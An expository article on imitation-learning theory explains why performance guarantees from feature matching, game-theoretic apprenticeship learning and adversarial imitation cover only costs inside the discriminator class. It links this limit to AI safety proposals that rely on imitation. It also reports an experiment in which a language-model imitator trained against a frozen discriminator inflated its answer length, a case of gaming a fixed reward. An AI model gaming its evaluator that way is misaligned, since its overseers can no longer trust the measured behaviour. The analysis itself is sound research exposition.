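# Imitation guarantees restricted to costs inside the discriminator class

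## What does an imitation guarantee promise, and about which costs?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to act from recordings of behaviour. Engineers use it where demonstrating a task is easier than writing down its goal. For example, a person steers a robot arm through a movement, or a large language model writes answers that a smaller model learns to reproduce. The recorded person or policy is the demonstrator (papers often write "expert"), and the trained policy is the imitator. Much of the theory aims to prove that the imitator will do about as well as the demonstrator. For a large family of methods, the proof covers only measures of performance that a set of test functions, fixed before training, can represent.

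### States, policies and costs

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the policy gives the probability of each action in the current state s. An action a is drawn from those probabilities, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In some papers, such as *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026), each run lasts a fixed number of steps T, called the horizon. In others, runs go on forever and the cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below one. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) calls the effective planning horizon. It takes the place of T and equals 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

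Demonstrations are recorded runs that list the states the demonstrator met and the actions it took, but not their costs. A cost function c assigns a number to every pair of state and action, and a harm is a cost that one wants to keep low. Many papers use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. The goal is to control the imitation gap, which is the imitator's expected total cost minus the demonstrator's. This measure is relative, so if the demonstrator's robot knocks over a shelf once in a hundred runs, an imitator with a gap of zero may do so just as often.

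### Costs as sums over the occupancy measure

Take a warehouse cart that runs for 100 steps, and let c be 1 at every step that the cart spends within a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is the expected number of close steps. Computing it does not require the order of events, only how often the cart is in each state and takes each action there. This table of frequencies is the occupancy measure. Scaled so that its entries sum to one, it is

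μ(s,a) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(state s and action a at step t).

Write ⟨μ, c⟩ for the weighted sum Σ μ(s,a)·c(s,a), which is the average cost per step. The expected total cost is then T·⟨μ, c⟩. If the demonstrator spends 2% of its steps close to people and the imitator 5%, the imitation gap is 100 × 0.03, or three extra close steps per run. (Conventions differ. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave out the scaling, so their entries sum to 1/(1−γ), and factors of the horizon turn up in different places from paper to paper.)

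The formula holds for every cost function, and a policy affects it only through its occupancy measure. A guarantee about costs is therefore a statement about the difference between the demonstrator's occupancy measure μ and the imitator's ν. If the two were equal, the cost gap would be zero for every cost that is a function of state and action.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function from the demonstrations and then optimises a policy for it. Ho and Ermon show that this makes the two occupancy measures equal when nothing restricts or penalises the choice of cost function. They also explain that exact matching is no use in practice. In a large environment, a finite set of recordings misses most state-action pairs, and exact matching would prevent the imitator from ever visiting a missing pair. It would also impose one constraint for each pair, which is far too many to handle.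 Practical methods therefore compare the two occupancy measures more coarsely.

### The discriminator class and a two-line proof

The coarser comparison goes through a discriminator class F, the set of functions of state and action that training may use to tell the imitator from the demonstrator. The matching error is the largest difference in average that any of them reveals:

ε = max over f in F of |⟨ν, f⟩ − ⟨μ, f⟩|.

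Mathematicians call a distance of this form an integral probability metric, a name that *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) traces to Müller in 1997. The class of all measurable functions with values between −1 and 1 gives the total variation distance, as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes, and the class of all functions with slope at most one gives the Wasserstein distance. For a general class, the distance is only a pseudometric, meaning that two different distributions can have distance zero between them.

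Now suppose that the cost c belongs to F. Then

imitation gap = T·⟨ν, c⟩ − T·⟨μ, c⟩ = T·(⟨ν, c⟩ − ⟨μ, c⟩)

≤ T · max over f in F of |⟨ν, f⟩ − ⟨μ, f⟩| = Tε.

The first line is arithmetic and holds for any cost. The second replaces the difference for the cost c with the largest difference over the class F. This step requires c to be in F, because otherwise the maximum over F could be smaller than the difference for c. In the cart example, a matching error of 0.01 would allow at most one extra close step per run. In the discounted setting, the bound is ε/(1−γ).

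The assumption that the true cost lies in the discriminator class recurs throughout the literature. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) works with rewards and requires the negative of the reward r to be in its class. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds the gap by the metric if the "test reward", the reward eventually used to judge the imitator, lies in the reward class. *MobILE* (2021), which deals with recordings of states without actions, assumes in a single numbered assumption that the discriminator class contains the true cost and the learner's model class contains the true dynamics.

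The factor T cannot be improved in general. Swamy and colleagues describe an environment with a cliff, where one wrong action at the start leaves the policy in a bad state for the rest of the run. An imitator that makes this mistake with probability ε incurs an average cost of ε per step and εT in total. The occupancy measure counts every step spent in the bad state, so a small matching error limits the consequences of a mistake as well as its frequency, provided that F contains a function that measures those consequences.

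### A class of constants

Xu and colleagues point out an extreme case in which F contains only constant functions, each taking a single value k at every state and action. Because the entries of an occupancy measure sum to one, the average of such a function is k under both the demonstrator and the imitator. The matching error is therefore zero for any two policies, even if one keeps a cart away from people and the other drives it straight at them.

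The theorem still holds. It bounds the gap by zero for constant costs, which is correct because every policy incurs them equally, but it gives no bound for the cost of driving close to people. Even a small reported matching error can't be interpreted without knowing which discriminator class was used to measure it.

Classes used in practice lie somewhere between the constants and all functions. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trains language models to imitate the answers of a stronger model. Each answer is reduced to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model, five topic proportions, and the length. The discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 functions in all. Its training objective can do no better than chance exactly when the averages of all 44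 agree between the two models' answers. Wiliński and colleagues write that the policy is "aligned only on the properties retained" by the features. The discriminator therefore can't distinguish two answers to a medical question that have the same scores, topics and length, even if one of them gives the wrong dose.

### Every cost in the class at once

Within the class, the guarantee is stronger than it may look. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) starts from a learner that knows only that the true cost belongs to some class. The learner therefore looks for one policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every cost in the class. Because the policy is fixed before the cost is chosen, an adversary could study the finished imitator, pick the cost in F that makes it look worst, and still find a gap of no more than Tε. If the cost were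 fixed first and the policy could depend on it, the guarantee would be nearly empty, since for any known cost some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's own.

This makes imitation useful when nobody can write the cost down, because naming a class that contains it is enough. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) defends the assumption that the class contains the true cost by arguing that this cost usually depends on a few key properties, and that people don't know how to weigh them against each other. That seems reasonable for a designer with a single task in mind, but it is harder to accept for harms, where the worry is often about a property nobody thought to include.

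The two-line proof gives no bound for a cost outside F, although a cost that is a weighted sum of functions in F, or close to one, still gets a bound with a larger constant or an added error. Without a bound, the imitator may do well on the cost, perhaps because the environment ties it to something that F measures, or it may do very badly, and ε is the same in both cases. The recordings can also limit which costs a guarantee covers. When they contain states but no actions, as in *MobILE*, two sequences of actions that lead through the same states are indistinguishable, so no discriminator can detect a cost that depends on which sequence the imitator chose.

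The restriction matters for AI safety because several proposals rely on imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a model that imitates safe humans would have many of the same safety benefits as its own proposal. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) bounds the probability of events that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes keeping a more capable planner close to an imitator of that kind. A guarantee restricted to a discriminator class can support such a proposal only for dangers that some function in the class detects.

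### Missing costs, weak optimisation and too little data

An imitator can also fall short on a cost inside the class because ε is large. Xu and colleagues split the matching error into three parts: the error of the best policy the learner can represent, the shortfall of the optimiser, which may stop before it reaches that policy, and the estimation error from having only m recorded state-action pairs. The estimation error grows with the richness of the discriminator class and includes a term 12Δ·√(log(2/δ)/m), where Δ bounds the size of the discriminators and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this term falls from about 0.23 for 10,000 pairs to 0.023 for a million, though both are loose worst-case figures.

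Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee has a similar structure. Apart from a term for the entropy bonus that their method adds to keep policies random, the gap is at most twice the largest error, over the reward class, in estimating the demonstrator's totals from the recordings. The error counts once because training compares the imitator with the recordings rather than the demonstrator, and again because even the demonstrator's own policy would not perfectly match a finite set of recordings. A restricted policy class adds one more term.

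ε does not include any error from a cost missing from the discriminator class, because the theorem assumes that the cost is in the class. With unlimited data, a perfect optimiser and a policy class that contains the demonstrator, ε goes to zero, but the gap between the learner and the demonstrator on a cost outside the class can stay the same. If the discriminator class contains only constant functions, ε is zero without any data.

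An experiment by Wiliński and colleagues helps distinguish the two kinds of failure. They fitted their discriminator once, froze it, and continued training the policy against it. The fitted weights favoured long answers, and the average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 532 in the demonstrations. Length was one of the eight features, so the class contained functions that would have exposed the mismatch, but the frozen discriminator could not be updated to use them. When they refitted it during training, the average stayed near 648 tokens. Refitting would not help with the wrong dose unless one of the scores happened to reflect it.

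Membership does not make a small ε easy to reach, either. Viano and colleagues call this assumption "reward realizability" and prove that in general it is not enough for efficient imitation over more than one step, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what it would do in new states. The inequality requires only membership, so the difficulty they identify must be in reducing ε.

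## Why does matching average features guarantee performance?

A driver trades off many things, such as following distance, distance from pedestrians, speed, a mild preference for one lane, and not changing lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they can drive competently but could not confidently say how much weight each of these should get. With their method, the designer only has to list them. The method then searches for a policy whose matching error is small for every possible weighting.

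### Costs as weighted sums of features

A feature φᵢ is a function that gives each state a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is touching another car and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true cost is a weighted sum of k features:

c(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), with |w₁| + … + |w_k| ≤ 1.

The designer knows the features, but the weights are unknown. The assumption was originally stated for rewards, but reversing the sign of every weight gives the same assumption for costs. The cost must be linear in the features, but Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) point out in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* that the features themselves can be arbitrarily complex nonlinear functions. The features can also depend on the action.

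The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the k features:

Φᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t φᵢ(sₜ) ].

Expectation is linear, so the expected total cost of π is w·Φ(π) = w₁Φ₁(π) + … + w_kΦ_k(π). For any cost in the class, the occupancy measure therefore affects the expected cost only through the k numbers Φ₁(π), …, Φ_k(π).

Write Φ_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations. For any weights that the assumption allows,

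|w·Φ(π) − w·Φ_D| = |w·(Φ(π) − Φ_D)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖Φ(π) − Φ_D‖₂ ≤ ‖Φ(π) − Φ_D‖₂.

Here ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. So if the imitator's feature expectations are within distance τ of the demonstrator's, the two policies' total costs differ by at most τ for any such w.

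This argument is the two-line proof with the discriminator class F taken to be all weighted sums of the features with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when w points in the same direction as the difference between the feature expectations, so the distance between them is exactly the largest gap over F. The tolerance τ applies to the discounted total, so the matching error per step is ε = (1−γ)τ.

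### Two ways to find a matching policy

Both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms assume that the learner can already solve the ordinary planning problem of finding the best policy for a known cost.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, for which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t ≤ τ, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the cost with those weights, add its feature expectations to the collection, and go back to step 2.

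Step 2 is a guess at what the demonstrator might be optimising, given that no policy found so far does as well at it. Geometrically, this step separates the point Φ_D from the collected points by the widest possible gap. Support vector machines, a standard classification method, solve the same problem.

When the algorithm stops, for every weighting, at least one policy in the collection performs within τ of the demonstrator. The designer can inspect the collection and choose a policy. Alternatively, the algorithm can draw one at random at the start of each run, using probabilities that put the average feature expectations within τ of Φ_D.

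The projection version replaces step 2 with simple arithmetic. It keeps one running point and sets each feature's cost weight in proportion to how far that point exceeds the demonstrator's total for that feature. Suppose a warehouse cart has two features, being close to a person and standing idle. The demonstrator's discounted totals are (1, 3) and the first policy's are (4, 4), so the excess is (3, 1). In the first round, closeness therefore gets three times the cost weight of idling. Suppose the best policy for that cost has totals (0, 5).

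The algorithm then moves the running point along the line from (4, 4) to (0, 5), stopping where it is closest to (1, 3). It stops about 65% of the way along, at (1.41, 4.65), which reduces the distance to the demonstrator from 3.16 to 1.70. The new excess is (0.41, 1.65), so in the next round the weight on idling is four times the weight on closeness. If the running point fell below the demonstrator on some feature, the weight on that feature would turn negative, and the next policy would be rewarded for having more of it.

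### How many iterations, and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem says that both versions stop after a number of iterations of order

k/((1−γ)²τ²) · log( k/((1−γ)τ) ).

The distance starts at no more than √k/(1−γ), and the proof shows that each iteration multiplies the remaining distance by at most √(k/(k + (1−γ)²τ²)). For 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and τ = 1, the starting distance is at most 31.6 and the factor is about 0.9995, which gives a bound of roughly 6,900 iterations. In the experiments described below, 30 iterations were enough.

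Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) improved the bound in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. They show that the projection version is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method from 1956, which minimises a convex function by solving a series of linear problems, in this case planning problems. The known analysis of that method removes the logarithm from the bound. The paper also adds steps that take probability away from early policies that turned out not to help. With these steps, the number of iterations grows only with log(1/τ), although the constant depends on the environment and the features.

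The second theorem concerns data, since in practice the learner has to estimate Φ_D from m recorded runs. With probability at least 1−δ, the imitator comes within τ of the demonstrator on every cost in the class if

m ≥ 2k/(τ(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The guarantee allows τ/2 for estimation error and τ/2 for imperfect matching. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded samples differs from its expectation, gives the number of runs needed to estimate a single feature to within τ/(2√k). The k inside the logarithm in the bound on runs comes from requiring this accuracy for all k features at once. If every feature is that accurate, the whole vector is within τ/2.

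With k = 10, a discount factor of 0.9, τ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,000 × ln 400, or about 12,000 recorded runs. The total cost can't exceed 10 in this setting, so an error of τ = 1 is a tenth of the maximum. Halving τ would quadruple the number of runs. The number of states appears in neither theorem, so a small set of features can keep the number of demonstrations manageable even in a very large environment.

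### The true cost stays unknown

Abbeel and Ng call step 2 an inverse reinforcement learning step, but they say the algorithm need not recover the true reward. In the cart example, the weights went from 3:1 to 1:4 in a single iteration. Each ratio shows only the direction in which the imitator still differs from the demonstrator, and is not an estimate of what the demonstrator cares about.

The guarantee doesn't need the true weights, since it covers every cost in the class at once. Nor does it need the demonstrator to be optimal, or even to be pursuing any cost in the class. (Both this paper and the 2007 paper discussed below remark that the guarantee weakens gradually if the true cost is only approximately a weighted sum of the features.)

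### A gridworld built from the features

The first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed, sending it in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave the algorithm one feature per region, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. To create a true reward, they gave each region a weight of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive weight otherwise, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

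When the algorithm was given the demonstrator's exact feature expectations, both versions converged at similar speeds over 30 iterations, with projection slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of recorded runs and compared their method with three simpler ones. One copied the demonstrator's action in every state where it had seen one, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on the actions the demonstrator took there. Feature matching approached the demonstrator's performance with a few recorded runs, far fewer than the copying method needed. The region-based policies never reached that level, because a single rule per region is too coarse. Specifying in advance which regions had non-zero rewards further reduced the number of runs that feature matching needed.

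These results suggest that the second theorem is very pessimistic. For 64 features and the discount factor of 0.99 used here, it requires about 100,000 runs to come within a tenth of the largest possible total. The reported score favors the method, though, because it is the score of the best policy in the returned collection, and a user who doesn't know the true reward would have to find that policy by inspection.

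The experiment could not test the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, because the true rewards were constructed as weighted sums of the same 64 features that the algorithm received. The experiment shows that matching works well when the assumption holds, but it does not show how often it holds. A reward that varied within a region, such as a penalty for one dangerous cell, would have tested the assumption.

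### Five driving styles

In the second experiment, a car drove on a simulated highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features indicated the car's current lane or roadside, and the other ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in that lane, with zero meaning a collision. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection.

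| Style | Time in collision: demonstrator | Time in collision: imitator | Time in right lane: demonstrator | Time in right lane: imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice (avoid cars, prefer the right lane) | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Nasty (hit as many cars as possible) | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane, avoiding cars | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
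| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |

The imitator reproduced every style recognisably, but not always closely. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of its time in the middle lane and its imitator 32%, so if each step in that lane had a cost of 1, their average costs would differ by 0.15 per step. The learned weights mostly made sense, with collisions penalised in the nice style and rewarded in the nasty one. In the last style, where the driver ignored other cars, the learned reward for collisions was slightly positive (0.0094), which was wrong but still produced about the right behaviour.

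There was no true reward here, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure performance and judged the videos and the feature averages instead. Those averages don't capture one of the things the paper lists as important in driving, "not changing lanes too often." The features record which lane the car is in but not whether it has just changed lanes, so two drivers could match on all 15 averages while one changes lanes far more often.

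### A game against the worst weighting

Abbeel and Ng's method matches the demonstrator in both directions, so an imitator of a bad demonstrator is guaranteed to do almost as badly, as the nasty driver shows. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), remove this upper limit on performance by changing the assumption about the weights. In terms of costs, the designer now knows that each feature is bad, or at least not good, so the weights can't be negative. The weights sum to one, and the features take values between −1 and 1.

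Syed and Schapire then treat learning as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the weights. The learner wants to save as much cost as possible relative to the demonstrator, and the adversary wants to keep that saving small. The value of the game is

v* = max over policies π of min over weights w of [ w·Φ_D − w·Φ(π) ].

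This value can't be negative, because the learner could copy the demonstrator and save zero under every weighting. The proof takes one more step, since the algorithm only mixes deterministic policies and the demonstrator may act at random. It uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to let the adversary move first, which fixes the cost, and some deterministic policy is always optimal for a fixed cost. The value is positive if some policy has less of every bad feature than the demonstrator. In the cart example, a policy with totals (0, 2) would save 1 on each feature compared with the demonstrator's (1, 3), and therefore 1 under any weighting.

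To solve the game, Syed and Schapire adapt the multiplicative-weights algorithm of Freund and Schapire. All k weights start equal. In each of T rounds, the learner computes the best policy for the current weighted cost and compares its feature totals with the demonstrator's. Each feature gets a score

gᵢ = ( (1−γ)(Φ_D,i − Φᵢ(π)) + 2 ) / 4,

which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the policy undercuts the demonstrator on feature i. The algorithm multiplies weight i by β^gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) is slightly below one, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Weight therefore shifts towards the features on which the imitator is doing worst. The output picks one of the T policies at random, each with equal probability.

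Zahavy and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Each round's policy is the best one for that round's weights, so it saves at least v* on that round's cost. Over many rounds, the multiplicative updates do nearly as well for the adversary as the best single weighting chosen in hindsight, with a shortfall of order √(ln k / T)/(1−γ). So even on the worst fixed weighting, the T policies together save at least v* minus this shortfall. With enough rounds and enough recorded runs,

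imitator's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost − v* + τ.

With k features, the bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, while Abbeel and Ng's grows with k ln k. Going from 10 to 100 features doubles this bound but raises Abbeel and Ng's more than tenfold.

### What the signs are worth

The improvement over the demonstrator comes entirely from knowing each feature's sign. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, explains that the weights carried the signs in the earlier method, while the features themselves carry them in the new one. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can list both the feature and its negative. Any improvement on one is then an equal loss on the other, which forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

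Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with three features, which encode speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't care about collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. The projection method reproduced that rate, while the game-based method cut it to 0.5 at the same speed. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied its 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The game-based method avoided both and drove at medium speed.

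The algorithm performed just as well without a demonstrator. Setting Φ_D to zero makes it look for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, and the resulting policy again drove at medium speed with no collisions and no off-road driving. So with the bad demonstrator, the good behaviour seems to have come mostly from the designer's features rather than the recordings.

In a follow-up, *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) scored imitators on 10,000 randomly drawn weightings of the same kind of features. Each of three demonstrators was the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The game-based imitators earned average rewards of 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74, while their demonstrators earned 8.25, 6.32 and 7.49. As in the gridworld, every test reward was a weighted sum of the listed features, and here the assumed sign of every weight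 was also correct.

If the designer gives speed the wrong sign, listing it as good, no cost in the class penalises speed for its own sake. An imitator could then drive faster than a careful demonstrator, and the difference would count as an improvement under the guarantee. Feature matching would at least keep the imitator near the demonstrator's speed.

### One minimax problem with two cost classes

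Ho and Ermon write both methods as the same problem. Choose the policy that minimises the largest gap over a cost class C:

min over π of max over c in C of ( expected total cost of π − expected total cost of the demonstrator ).

The methods differ only in C. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the linear class, which contains the weighted sums of the features with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Syed and Schapire use the convex class, in which the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The inner maximum has a simple formula in each case:

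- Linear class: ‖Φ(π) − Φ_D‖₂, the distance between the feature expectations.
- Convex class: the largest of the differences Φᵢ(π) − Φ_D,i, the worst excess on any single feature.

The worst-case weights point in the same direction as the difference in the linear class, and fall entirely on one feature in the convex class. The cart policy from the earlier example scores 1 lower than the demonstrator on both features, so the difference is (−1, −1). Over the linear class the largest gap is √2 ≈ 1.41, because the class contains costs that penalise the cart for staying away from people. Minimising this gap would push the cart back towards the demonstrator's behaviour. Over the convex class the largest gap is −1, so the policy is at least 1 better on every cost in the class.

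*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that matching average features in a given norm guarantees performance for exactly the costs whose weights lie in the unit ball of the dual norm, so choosing a distance also chooses the cost class. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute weights sum to at most one, and the matching norm for that class is the largest difference on any single feature. Their algorithm instead matches in Euclidean distance, which is its own dual, so it covers more costs than their theorem states but needs more data. The factor k in front of the logarithm in their bound comes from converting accuracy on each feature into Euclidean distance. Syed and Schapire's bound works feature by feature and doesn't have this factor, and they believe it can be removed for the projection method too.

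Syed and colleagues suggest reading k as a measure of how much the learner knows about the true reward. If k = 1, the single feature is the reward, and imitation reduces to ordinary planning. If there is one feature for every state-action pair, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure itself, and the learner knows essentially nothing about which policies are better.

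## Where do adversarial imitation and moment matching assume that the cost is in the class?

The assumption is easy to find in feature matching, because the designer lists the features and assumes the cost is a weighted sum of them. Later methods replace the list with a neural network or an abstract class of functions. Their performance guarantees still need a condition on the true cost, but it may appear only in a definition or in the step that infers good performance from a small distance between learner and expert.

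### Fewer costs, fewer constraints

Ho and Ermon start from the largest possible class, all functions of state and action, and add a regulariser ψ, which attaches a penalty ψ(c) to each cost function c. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a cost with a low penalty under which the demonstrator does better than other policies. They prove that optimising a policy for this cost solves

min over π of [ ψ*(ν − μ) − H(π) ], where ψ*(x) = max over c of [ ⟨x, c⟩ − ψ(c) ].

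Here ν and μ are the occupancy measures of the imitator and the demonstrator, and H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its actions are. Choosing a penalty on costs therefore amounts to choosing how to measure the distance between ν and μ.

A constant ψ gives the exact matching described earlier, because an arbitrarily large cost can then magnify any difference between ν and μ. Each value c(s,a) acts as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint ν(s,a) = μ(s,a). If ψ is instead zero for weighted sums of k features and infinite for all other costs, only k multipliers remain, and they enforce only the equality of the k feature averages. On a warehouse grid with 2,500 cells and five actions, using two features would reduce the 12,500 constraints to two.

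In a passage headed "Cons of apprenticeship learning", Ho and Ermon write that unless the true cost lies in the class, a policy can beat the demonstrator on every cost in the class without being the demonstrator's policy. They add that linear classes are often too restrictive unless their features are designed very carefully. They explain that apprenticeship learning in effect encodes the demonstrator's policy as a cost function and then recovers a policy from it, so the recovery fails if no cost in the class explains the demonstrator's behaviour well.

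This passage involves two different conditions. A performance guarantee requires the class to contain the cost used to judge the imitator. For exact imitation, the class must contain some cost for which the demonstrator's policy is optimal (with the entropy term included), whether or not anyone cares about that cost. For example, if a cart driver's policy is optimal in this sense for a weighted sum of speed and closeness to people, an exact imitator would also match the driver on battery wear, even though battery wear is not in the class. But a designer rarely has reason to believe that a short list of features explains a person's behaviour exactly.

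Ho and Ermon compared their method with feature matching and the game-based method on nine simulated control tasks, using the same policy network and the same amount of training. On the task with a four-legged robot, both older methods did worse than choosing actions at random. On the physics-simulator tasks, apart from a simple reaching task, their method almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. These results fit their account of restrictive cost classes, although they scored the imitators only on each task's single true cost.

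### The ideal discriminator and the network

The new method is generative adversarial imitation learning. Its regulariser allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and its penalty grows without limit as the costs of the demonstrator's own state-action pairs approach zero. The resulting distance is

max over D of [ E_ν log D(s,a) + E_μ log(1 − D(s,a)) ],

where D ranges over all functions with values between 0 and 1. This is the best score that any classifier can achieve at telling the imitator's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The best classifier is D = ν/(ν + μ), and its score equals, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence

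JS = ½ KL(ν, m) + ½ KL(μ, m), with m = ½(ν + μ).

KL(p, q) = Σ p·log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p is from q.

With the ideal discriminator, the only assumption about the true cost is that it is bounded. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only if ν and μ are equal, and a small value limits the gap on every bounded cost. For a cost between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average costs per step differ by at most √(2·JS). A divergence of 0.005 therefore allows a difference of 0.1 per step, or ten extra close steps in a run of 100. Xu and colleagues prove bounds of this form for several divergences, each linear in the horizon and proportional to the square root of the divergence.

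But no program can search over all functions. In Ho and Ermon's algorithm, D is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and it receives one gradient step after each batch of new runs. No particular D can score above the maximum over all functions, so the network can only underestimate the divergence. Suppose the demonstrator never comes within a metre of a person and the imitator always does. The two occupancy measures don't overlap, so the divergence takes its largest possible value, log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the network's inputs omit people's positions, and the two policies otherwise move alike, its best output is ½ everywhere, which gives an estimated divergence of zero.

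Ho and Ermon's remark that their method can imitate a demonstrator exactly applies to the ideal objective. When a network replaces the ideal discriminator, Xu and colleagues suggest treating the method as minimising a "neural network distance", the matching error for the class of functions the network can represent. The designer never writes this class down, but it depends on the inputs, the architecture and any limits on the weights or slopes.

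More computing power would not remove the restriction. In a continuous environment the imitator almost never returns to exactly a recorded state, so an unrestricted classifier could memorise the recordings and separate them perfectly from the imitator's behaviour. The estimated divergence would then stay at log 2 however good the imitator was. Xu and colleagues cite a related result from work on generative adversarial networks, the image-generation method that inspired this one, that the Jensen-Shannon divergence may fail to generalise even from plenty of samples. Learning from recordings therefore requires some restriction on the class, which brings back the assumption that the true cost is in it.

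### A distance defined by the reward class

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measure success only by reward functions in a class R. They define the distance between two policies, d_R, as the matching error with R as the discriminator class. Their main theorem bounds how much further the trained policy is from the demonstrator, in this distance, than the closest available policy. The bound shrinks as the recordings grow, provided that R is not too rich. They work out the bound when R consists of weighted sums of kernel features and when it consists of neural networks with bounded weights.

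Chen and colleagues never assume that the true reward is in R. They include it in their description of the environment, but their theorem neither assumes nor concludes anything about it. To get a performance guarantee, a reader has to add the assumption that the true reward is in R, and the performance gap per step is then at most d_R. Xu and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues' paper does not bound the performance gap.

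Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, use the same distance with a class of rewards linear in given features. They say that a policy's performance depends on both the distance and how rich the reward set is. Their bounds are on the distance, and their regret, the total shortfall during training, is also a maximum over the reward set. Reading "regret" as shortfall on the task itself therefore assumes that the task's reward is in the set.

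### The compatible coefficient

Xu and colleagues do bound performance, and they weaken the membership assumption. The true cost need not be in the class F, only in its span, which means that it can be written as

c = b + w₁f₁ + … + w_nf_n

for a constant b, some weights and some functions f₁, …, f_n in F. There may be many ways to do this. The compatible coefficient, written ‖c‖_F, is the smallest possible total |w₁| + … + |w_n|. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem gives

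imitation gap ≤ ‖c‖_F/(1−γ) · ( A + E + O ).

In the matching error above, A is the error of the best policy the learner can represent, E is the estimation error and O is the optimiser's shortfall. E is the sum of the term 12Δ·√(log(2/δ)/m) given earlier and 2R(μ) + 2R(ν), where R is the Rademacher complexity of F on a sample from each policy. R measures how closely the best function in F can match random labels of +1 or −1 given to the sampled pairs.

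The coefficient comes from substituting the weighted sum into the gap. The constant b cancels because both occupancy measures sum to one, which leaves

|⟨ν, c⟩ − ⟨μ, c⟩| = |Σ wᵢ(⟨ν, fᵢ⟩ − ⟨μ, fᵢ⟩)| ≤ Σ |wᵢ|·ε.

(Weights can be negative, so this step needs ε to limit differences in both directions. Xu and colleagues define their distance without the absolute value, in which case the class should also contain the negative of each function.)

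For the warehouse cart, let f₁ be 1 within one metre of a person and f₂ be 1 within two metres, and suppose the harm is driving between one and two metres from a person. This cost is f₂ − f₁, so its coefficient is 2. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is two extra steps per run. Adding this cost to the class would reduce the coefficient to 1 and, if ε stayed the same, the bound to one step.

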